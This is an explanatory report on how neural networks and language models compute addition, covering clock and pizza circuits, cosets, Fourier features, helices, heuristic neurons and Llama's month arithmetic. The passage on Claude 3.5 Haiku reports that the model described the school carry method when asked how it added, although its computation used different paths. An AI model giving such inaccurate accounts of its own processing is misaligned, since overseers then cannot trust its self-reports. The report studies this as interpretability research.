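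All this could still have been a correlation, so they removed parts of the computation (ablation) and measured the effect on the loss, the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers that training tries to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise. When they deleted the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

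They also tracked how the method developed during training. The network soon memorised its training examples, but it failed on new sums until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. To study what happened before the jump, the team measured the network's performance using only the five frequencies, and its performance on the training examples with those frequencies removed. The network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes, built the trigonometric circuit between then and pass 9,400, and then removed the memorised answers. The circuit was therefore largely in place before test accuracy rose.

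A computer can run all the Fourier transforms, regressions and ablations, but people had to notice the waves, choose the Fourier transform, and recognise the angle-sum identity in a pair of nearly equal coefficients. Someone who had never learned trigonometry could have produced the same table of coefficients without seeing that it described addition. The ablations and tracking came later and depended on knowing which frequencies to keep. The decisive steps relied on mathematics the researchers already knew, which matters for any search for unfamiliar methods.

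In repeat runs, four more networks with the same design used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained 100 networks on modular arithmetic in two made-up languages with separate words for the numbers. In every network, removing the chosen Fourier directions cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points.

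They also worked out that there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers modulo 113 without making any addition false. One is to multiply every number by 14, which turns frequency 1 into frequency 14. So nothing in the task makes one frequency better than another, which would explain why the frequencies differ between runs.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls Nanda's method the clock, because working out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten ends at one also involves adding angles. A person reading a clock doesn't multiply cosines as the network does, though. The person also moves through the hours in order, while in a network using frequency 14, the numbers next to 17 on the circle are 9 and 25. The trigonometry is taught in school, but hardly anyone uses it to add, so the method counts as unfamiliar.

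Zhong's team trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them seemed to use a different method. It starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions, at angles $A$ and $B$, which requires no multiplication:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos A + \cos B,\ \sin A + \sin B\big) = \cos\tfrac{A-B}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{A+B}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{A+B}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum. For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, it is about (0.60, 0.21), which is at 19.1°, half of 38.2°. But the first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of pairs with the same sum therefore lie along a line through the centre, and the points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza.

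To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to ignore which side of the centre it is on and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can make an absolute value ($|x|$ is ReLU of $x$ plus ReLU of $-x$). Trained networks use a more complicated version of this. The resulting score is approximately

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

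The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second is the clock's score. In the example, the first factor is 0.63, and it falls to zero when the inputs are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint is the same whether the sum is 8 or 10.

A network's score for the right answer should depend on $a-b$ if it uses the pizza method, but not if it uses the clock. The two methods also differ in how the score responds to small changes in the inputs' vectors. In the pizza method, the score depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so making the same small change to either one has the same effect. In the clock method, the effect of changing $a$'s vector depends on $b$'s vector, and making the same change to $b$'s vector instead generally has a different effect.

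Zhong's team compared a standard transformer with one that always paid equal attention to both numbers. The two effects had an average similarity of 99% in the equal-attention network and 33% in the standard one. When the researchers kept only one circle in the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They then trained networks with various mixtures of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

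This is good evidence that the two kinds of network produce different patterns of scores, but weaker evidence about how they produce them. As Chun Hei Yip and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong's team listed the MLP's outputs for every possible input, which establishes that the MLP doubles the angle but doesn't explain how.

### Representations or cosets

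A similar dispute arose over a harder task. Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of things that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine such shuffles and proposed that the networks had learned a general form of the trigonometric method. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each member $a$ of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combination, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$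 undoes $c$. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$, so the score becomes $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is the clock's score again.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found a different method. A coset here is a set of shuffles that share an effect, such as the 24 that move card 1 to slot 3. Suppose a neuron has to test whether two shuffles together move card 1 to slot 5. The first shuffle puts card 1 in some slot, and the second moves the card in some slot to slot 5. Together they move card 1 to slot 5 exactly when those two slots are the same.

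So the neuron can give the first shuffle a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 according to where it puts card 1, and give the second shuffle the opposite value for the matching slot. The two values cancel only when the slots match. Together, 25 such tests, one for each pairing of card and slot, identify the combined shuffle without any matrix multiplication.

If the matrix account is right, the matrices should appear in the network's weights and their products in its hidden layer. Stander's team found neither, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They found that the vast majority of neurons respond almost identically to all the shuffles in a coset, as they should if the coset account is right.

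The most telling test replaced the network's ReLUs with absolute values, without any retraining. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is zero, as it should when the slots match, but also when its input is negative. An absolute value is zero only when its input is zero. The coset account therefore implies that the replacement should improve the network. It did, reducing the average loss from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

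The original evidence for matrices was ambiguous. The networks' scores do correlate with traces of representations, but Stander's team proved that a network that only counts shared cosets would show the same correlation. The two methods differ in more than notation, since shuffles of five cards have 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, and only seven basic representations. For shuffles, the coset account has better evidence.

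The coset explanation doesn't carry over directly to Nanda's network, which adds numbers modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the only subgroups are zero alone and the whole set of numbers, so a neuron has no useful cosets to detect.

### Approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by allowing cosets to be approximate. When adding modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every 66/11 = 6 numbers, so its response depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Numbers with the same remainder form an exact coset. Modulo 113, a neuron with frequency 14 repeats every 8.07 numbers, so it responds in almost the same way to numbers with the same remainder after division by 8, at least when they are fairly close together. This is why 1, 9, 25 and 33, which all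 leave a remainder of 1, as 17 does, were such close rivals to 17.

On this view, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the number that best fits all the cosets gets the highest total score. McCracken's team calls this approximate form of residue arithmetic the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, and argues that all the networks they studied use it, whether researchers had labelled them clocks or pizzas. If so, the labels describe only how a network carries out the method, just as two programs can run the same search but store the list of places left to visit differently.

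If this idea is right, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The theorem implies that for modulus 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by 0.1 per frequency. For a modulus of one million, twelve are enough. The trained networks followed this logarithmic pattern for both prime and composite moduli. When a modulus allowed exact cosets, as 66 does, networks of every type tended to use them.

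Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors were an exception that nobody on the team could explain. They used every available frequency, and adding either learned vectors or another layer reduced this to a handful of frequencies.

The theory assumes that the input to each first-layer neuron is one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, with no products. This is compatible with the products of sines and cosines that Nanda's team described, because they were describing the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, rather than the inputs that McCracken's team described. The ReLU itself could do much of the multiplication, since applying it to a sum of two waves creates products of them. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found the same simple inputs in a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59, although they analysed only one training run. That network used the same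 circuit whether the numbers were given directly or as variables defined earlier in the text.

In May 2025, McCracken's team treated the clock and the pizza as different ways to carry out one plan. By December, largely the same group had concluded in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock, as Zhong described it, doesn't occur in practice. They looked at all the neurons with a given frequency together. In a true clock, the inputs to these neurons should trace a circle, with each pair of numbers at the angle of its sum. In a pizza, they should fill a disc, because midpoints lie inside the circle. The inputs filled a disc in both kinds of network, including a clock network downloaded from Zhong's collection.

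The test gave a different result, a doughnut shape in four dimensions, for a network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of mixed together. But across hundreds of trained networks, the supposed clocks and pizzas were nearly indistinguishable on this measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also showed that the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, so they regard all of these networks as one family.

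The accounts of modular addition now agree that these networks represent numbers as angles at a few frequencies and that the combined score peaks at the right answer. They agree less about the step between the two. The December result makes it unlikely that standard transformers do most of their multiplication in the attention heads, but Nanda's team did find two heads that multiply, and Zhong's two kinds of network differ in how their scores depend on $a-b$. The approximate remainder theorem is general enough to fit either method, so it can't settle the question. Its extension to other groups is still a conjecture, based on evidence from two extremes, modular addition and shuffles.

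Many networks don't arrange numbers in circles, so this account doesn't cover them. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59 and applied a strict test for circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong's team left the question of how these networks add for later work.

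## Whether pretrained language models add this way

Nanda's network learned only to add modulo 113, and a circle is a natural way to represent numbers that wrap around. A language model learns addition as a by-product of predicting text. Its sums don't wrap around (50 + 80 is 130, not 17 as it would be modulo 113), so there was little reason to expect it to use circles.

### Waves in the answer scores

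Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) were the first to report Fourier features in pretrained language models, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They took GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and trained it further on questions like "Put together 15 and 93" until it got 99.7% of unseen questions right. The questions used only numbers up to 260, so that every number and every answer was a single token.

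To see which answers a layer makes more likely, the team multiplied the layer's output by the matrix that normally turns the final stream into scores. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all the even numbers, the one in layer 45 raised those of numbers ending in 8, and most MLPs also raised those of numbers close to 108. Plotted against the candidate answers, such scores form waves. A wave of period 2 peaks at every even number, while a wave of period 520 has one broad peak. Across all the questions, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

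The team then filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (periods up to about 10) and measured the accuracy again. Without a filter, it was 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit this pattern. Without the long waves in its MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in attention, it was off by less than six. So the model seems to work out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately, then combine them.

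The pretrained model learned to add this way from ordinary text. When Zhou's team trained the same network on sums from scratch, its accuracy was 94.4%, it had no strong short waves, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained from scratch got 54% right. When the team gave it the number vectors from a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it got 100%.

The extra training might have changed GPT-2-XL's method, so the team also tested two unmodified models, GPT-J and Phi-2, with four worked examples in the prompt. Both had the same short waves, and 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten. This evidence is weaker because the waves are only a correlation, and a person who forgets to carry also misses by ten.

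### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran a stricter test on models with no extra training. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They proposed that the activation for a number $a$ has the form

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

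with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. $B(a)$ is a list of nine numbers, and $C$ is a matrix that gives each of them a direction in the stream. With a single period, this would be an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. Adding one to the number moves it part of the way round a circle and a little way up. With four periods, it moves round four circles at once, and all four share the same upward direction. A Fourier transform suggested periods 2, 5 and 10. The researchers added 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people count in base ten.

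The researchers tested the formula by patching. Suppose the model is working on 12 + 59. They replace its activation at "12" with the one the formula gives for 36, and measure how much the score of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, goes up. In GPT-J, at the best layer, copying in the real activation for the right number raised the score by 8.34 on average, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The circles without the upward direction raised it by 6.83, the nine directions along which the real activations vary most by 6.13, and a polynomial in $a$ by 3.09. The helix therefore had about 86% of the effect of the full activation, using nine numbers instead of 4,096. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, it had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

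GPT-J then computes the sum in three stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and the MLPs from layer 19 onwards turn it into scores for the answers. About 1% of the neurons are enough to get 80% of the sums right. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of these neurons with simple waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, which preserved about 75% of the performance.

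In their account, the MLPs do most of the computation, whereas in Zhou's filtering results, attention contributed more than the MLPs to the short waves. These findings may be compatible, because some late attention heads in GPT-J pass on a sum that earlier MLPs have already computed, and a filter on attention would remove that copy too.

Two larger gaps remain. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method a clock, but they couldn't isolate the step that turns the angles of $a$ and $b$ into the angle of $a+b$, which is where clocks and pizzas differ. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour in Llama than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

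Still, the helix helps explain why a model wouldn't just put numbers on a line and add their positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a line fitted GPT-J's number vectors very well ($R^2$ = 0.997). Yet adding along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. On a long line, neighbouring numbers are so close together that a tiny error changes the answer.

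### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama 3 models and came to a different conclusion. They patched one neuron at a time and found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the later half of Llama-3-8B were enough for each arithmetic operation. Then they plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers.

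Many of the plots had simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, which helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, when the result has a certain remainder, or when the two numbers are equal. A program sorted 91% of the neurons into types like these. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its rule slightly more likely, and the right answer ends up most likely because it fits many rules at once. Nikankin's team calls this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a proper algorithm and a memorised table.

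Silencing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the questions that the type's rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less. The model's errors seem to come from weak support for the right answer rather than from too few matching neurons. Questions that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

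The team argues that Fourier features are only part of the explanation. They also admit that people chose the types of rule, so the labels depend on which patterns people thought of. This dependence matters for the disagreement because a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 fits both "the result leaves remainder 8 after division by 10" and "a wave of period 10".

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

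Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* provides a third account. Jack Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "36+59=". They found two parallel paths. One adds rough values and gets a sum of around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number ending in 5 within a few units of 92 is 95.

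When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. They found no sign of this method in the graph. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by predicting answers, and nothing in training required the two to match. People can also be wrong about how they add, as the dispute over small sums showed, but with the model, researchers could compare the description with the computation.

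### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies agree on the broad plan. Claude's rough path serves the same purpose as Zhou's long waves and Nikankin's range neurons, and its last-digit path serves the same purpose as the short waves and the remainder neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes the Claude result as separate coarse and fine processing, a description that would fit GPT-2-XL equally well.

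The two accounts also describe the model at different levels. The Fourier account covers what many neurons represent together, while the heuristics account covers what makes each neuron respond. For example, a circle of period 10 needs neurons that respond to particular last digits.

Claude's last-digit path looks more like a lookup table than a rotation, because it has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. But some of this difference may come from Anthropic's method, which breaks activations into pieces that are rarely active. This could cut a smooth circle into separate arcs that each look like a table entry. A lookup table and a rotation give the same last digit for every pair of numbers, so the outputs can't show which one Claude uses.

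Some of the conflict is real, though. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 must also peak at 65 and 265, but a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has only one peak. It is also unclear how a neuron that responds when the two numbers are equal would fit with a helix. Finally, the simple waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons failed to reproduce about a quarter of the performance, so the model may also use other kinds of rules.

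### Six months after August

In the most detailed study of addition in a pretrained model, Feucht and colleagues examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers the question that opened this report, which month comes six months after August. They found that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, with December next to January, where moving halfway round would also give the answer.

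The researchers mainly use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which they predict the result beforehand. They first hypothesize which quantities the model represents, such as the starting month and the number of months to add, and then copy one of these from one question into another. If they copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, which is two months after October.

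The difficulty is knowing which part of an activation holds the starting month. Distributed alignment search finds it by optimisation. It looks for a few perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and replaces the original question's activation $h_o$ with

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^T h_c - R^T h_o)$$

where $h_c$ is the activation from the question being copied. This swaps the coordinates along the chosen directions and leaves everything else alone. The search adjusts $R$, but not the model, until the swap produces the predicted answers as often as possible.

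For questions about months, eight directions were enough. On pairs of questions that the search hadn't seen, swapping the starting month at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, gave the predicted answer 93% of the time, and swapping the number of months to add did so 97.5% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and it became possible to swap the answer as a whole. So much of the combining of the starting month with the number of months happens in this MLP. The same layer also combined the two inputs for weekdays, hours and plain sums like "6+8=".

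A search trained to find directions that produce the right answers could find some that change the model's output without being part of its normal method. Feucht's team therefore ran a test that no search had been trained on, in which they patched between different kinds of question.

Copying the result of "6+8=" into any question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make it answer 14. Patches from months into sums gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced the name of a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September. At this point, then, it has a total that hasn't yet wrapped around.

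The circle of months seems to play no part in this step. It was detectable at the word "August" in every part of the model, but at the last token, where the model computes the sum, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

This also explains why Llama has trouble with questions that run past December. For questions that it got wrong, patching into a plain sum still revealed the correct total in 63% of cases. When asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, the model can add 10 and 20, but it often fails to turn 30 into June. Feucht's team didn't study how the model makes that last conversion when it succeeds.

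### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues looked in layer 18 for ones whose output points mostly along the directions that hold the answer to a plain sum. They found 28, or 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, and on questions up to twelve months ahead from 81% to 37%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer's MLP to zero instead only lowered accuracy to 86% and 78%, respectively.

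The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds to sums at regular intervals and writes to a circle with the same period. Their outputs on a circle are arrows of different lengths, which add up to an arrow that points roughly at the sum. Two of the neurons respond only to whether the sum is odd or even. Silencing just those two shifted some of the model's confidence from the right month to its neighbours.

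The neurons may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. That step requires multiplication, and each of Llama's neurons multiplies two measurements of the stream. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one measurement mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add, as multiplying the two would require. On plain sums, however, all 28 mix the two numbers in both measurements, so this isn't yet a derivation of the clock formula from the neurons.

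This account of Llama's neurons fits both earlier ones. A neuron that responds to every tenth sum is a remainder rule in Nikankin's terms, and it's also one of the arrows that make up a Fourier feature.

The steering evidence is weaker. The team trained probes on plain sums to read a number's position on each circle, then used them to rotate the circles while the model answered questions about months. Setting the circles to 6 made the model more likely to answer June, whatever the question was. But the team had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and even then steering worked on most targets for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, calls the story compelling but incomplete for this reason.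 As with the Gemma feature, steering this strong may make the circles seem more important than they are. Patching between tasks avoids this problem because it used activations the model produced itself.

The results for weekdays are also messy. Patching worked best with Monday numbered as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday numbered as 0. Silencing the 28 neurons makes the model's answers about weekdays worse, but nobody knows how the model numbers the days.

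### Six plus eight on four circles

A plain sum shows what each circle contributes. The positions are remainders, which add as they do in residue arithmetic.

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Numbers at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, ... |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34, ... |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 114, 214, ... |

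The three small circles together determine only the answer's last digit, 4. To choose 14 over 4 and 24, the model also needs a larger circle or a rough estimate of the answer's size. It couldn't rely on the circle of period 100 alone, because 13 and 15 are only 3.6° from 14 on that circle. On the circle of period 2, they are on the opposite side from 14.

We can see the effect by adding up each candidate's clock scores on all four circles, weighted equally. The right answer, 14, scores 4. Its neighbours, 13 and 15, score only 1.12, while 4 and 24 score 3.81, so an answer that is off by ten is easier to confuse with the right one than an answer that is off by one.

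GPT-J makes these mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether it was failing to carry. If it were, answers that were ten too low would have been more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, but they weren't.

Llama also has circles with periods 20 and 50, which help a lot. With all six circles, 24 scores only 3.12 out of a possible 6. Even these circles can't separate 14 from 114, because adding 100 makes a whole number of turns on every one. This may be why the patched model sometimes answered 114. Feucht's team suggests that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds in questions about months, because these never involve large totals.

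### Spikes that mean nothing

Much of the evidence for circles starts with a Fourier transform of a model's number vectors. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be misleading. It found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system it examined, including simple word vectors. The same spikes appear without a model, in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

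They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens. One was a transformer, and another was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer. But the team also trained linear probes to read remainders from the number vectors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer's probes scored 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit, while the LSTM's stayed at chance on both.

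They prove that a spike is necessary for such a probe to work, but not sufficient. If the number vectors have no strength at period $T$ or at the shorter waves that fit into it exactly, no linear probe can read the remainder after division by $T$ better than chance. But even with an arbitrarily large spike, every linear probe may do barely better than chance.

We can illustrate the second half by placing numbers along a line. Suppose a number's position is its last digit plus $B$ times the number formed by its other digits. If $B$ is tiny, 37, 47 and 57 are all close to 7, well away from the numbers that end in 6. If $B$ is 1, 37 is at 3 + 7 = 10, and so are 46 and 55, so we can't tell the last digit from the position. The spike is the same size in both cases because it depends only on the *average* position of the numbers with each last digit, and the gaps between those averages haven't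 changed. Similarly, in the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups overlapped.

Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is. The spikes remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The spikes can therefore come from how common each number is alone, while readable remainders depend on the contexts in which numbers appear.

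This weakens any claim that rests on spikes alone, including part of the evidence from GPT-J and Phi-2. It doesn't affect the evidence from Zhou's filters, the patches with helices, or the experiments on Llama's 28 neurons, because those all involved changing the model and measuring the effect.

The same caution applies to the claim that all language models represent numbers alike. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from three families and found that their 63 strongest frequencies were identical. The counts might explain much of that agreement. The paper's better evidence is that probes built from sine waves could read the exact value of a number inside the models when it appeared in ordinary sentences. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate on numbers they hadn't seen in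 training.

### Multiplication and mistakes

Nobody has explained multiplication as well as addition. Rotating a circle adds numbers, but no equally simple step multiplies them. When Kantamneni and Tegmark asked GPT-J to multiply numbers by 1.5, patching in the helix raised the right answer's score by 5.16, while patching in the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.65. For addition, the helix had raised the score more than such directions did, so the model probably uses something in addition to the helix for multiplication.

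The important neurons also differ between operations. Nikankin's team found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and found that each of the four operations had a core of neurons shared across these formats.

They also looked at questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. This goes a little too far, because the copied neurons are in the later half of the model. The successful run may already have worked out the answer by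 then, so copying them could transfer the answer. The experiment does show that both formats use the same route to the output, but the failure could have begun much earlier.

Štefánik and colleagues link the circles to mistakes more directly. They report that the more precisely a model's activations follow the sine waves, the more accurate its arithmetic is, and that strengthening the waves can reduce its errors.

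### How unfamiliar the method is

Few people would recognise this as a way to add, but specialists would recognise all of its parts. The circle of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle of period 10 represents the last digit. Keeping several remainders is close to residue arithmetic, although the textbook version avoids divisors with common factors, such as 5 and 10. Turning remainders into angles is Fourier analysis. People also use the same broad plan to check a sum, by estimating its size and working out its exact last digit.

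A language model's circles are partly a product of human numerals, because their periods depend on the base in which people write numbers. Fu's team trained transformers on sums written in different bases. In base 10, the networks learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they learned them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance; 16 can't be split into smaller factors that share no divisor other than 1. In Nanda's network, by contrast, the frequencies varied from one training run to the next.

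How strange Llama's method seems also depends on how closely one looks. To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as month eight, adds six and converts the total back into a month, which is one of the ordinary ways people do it. Goodfire suspects that nobody shares Llama's method, but only the addition step is unusual. That step counts as an unfamiliar method because people don't add by rotating several circles at once. It still belongs with the concepts that have names and textbooks, far from any that can't be translated into human terms.

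That familiarity helped researchers find it. Goodfire says the team wouldn't have discovered the addition module without earlier work on Fourier features. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people count in tens, and Nikankin's program could sort neurons only into types people had already thought of. About 9% of the important neurons fitted none of those types, and Nikankin's team found no clear pattern when inspecting them by hand.

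## Searching for unfamiliar features

Researchers recognised the circles in Llama because they already knew what Fourier features look like. They can't recognise concepts that people don't have, so to search for these they have to start from the model's activations, find something the model clearly uses, and only then try to work out what it means.

### Why starting from labels finds familiar concepts

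To learn how a model represents the past tense, researchers often use contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the chosen property, such as "she walks home" and "she walked home". They subtract the average activation on the present-tense texts from the average on the past-tense texts, and treat the result as the model's direction for the past tense.

Now suppose the model also keeps track of some property that nobody has thought of. If the past tense has strength $p$ and direction $W_p$, and the unknown property has strength $q$ and direction $W_q$, the subtraction gives

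$$(\bar p_{\text{past}} - \bar p_{\text{present}})\,W_p + (\bar q_{\text{past}} - \bar q_{\text{present}})\,W_q$$

where a bar means an average. If the unknown property is equally strong in both sets of texts, the second term is zero, however much the model relies on it. If it's stronger in one set, its direction gets mixed into the answer and the researcher calls the mixture "past tense". Either way, the unknown property stays unknown.

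Probes have the same problem, and some methods even fix the list of possible answers. Network Dissection, which Pierucci and colleagues mention, compares each unit of an image network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, textures, materials and colours.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels during training, but a team that keeps only the features it can describe well throws away exactly the ones that matter here. It is possible to find structure first and interpret it later. Pierucci's team points to TweetyBERT, a network that learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from recordings without labels. (Biologists already had names for notes and syllables, so this shows that the order of work is feasible, not that it turns up anything new.)

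### A search that leaves naming until last

Pierucci and colleagues propose a protocol for language models that works in this order. Their paper doesn't run it. It also applies to any structure inside a model and leaves open where the candidates come from. The usual source is a sparse autoencoder, so it makes sense to add two things that aren't in their proposal: training a dictionary, and training it again from different random seeds, the starting points for the autoencoder's weights. The whole search then goes like this:

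1. Train a dictionary on activations from a wide range of texts, without labels.
2. Keep the features that recur across prompts, datasets and seeds.
3. Change each feature's strength and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.
4. Repeat the test on fresh data, with the procedure fixed beforehand.
5. Describe the feature's geometry.
6. Try to name it.

The second step requires a way to tell whether two dictionaries contain the same feature. One way is to compare the features' directions. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the best match among 100,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07. If a feature's closest match in the second dictionary has a cosine of 0.9, the match is very unlikely to be due to chance. Real activations aren't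 spread evenly over all directions, which makes chance matches closer than they would be between random directions, so it's also worth checking that the two features are active on the same tokens.

The third step asks whether

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

where $Z$ is the feature's strength, $Y$ is something measurable in the model's output, and "do" means that the researcher sets the strength instead of waiting for a text that produces it. The outcome doesn't have to be anything people care about. In one of Pierucci's examples, $Y$ is whether the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter *a*.

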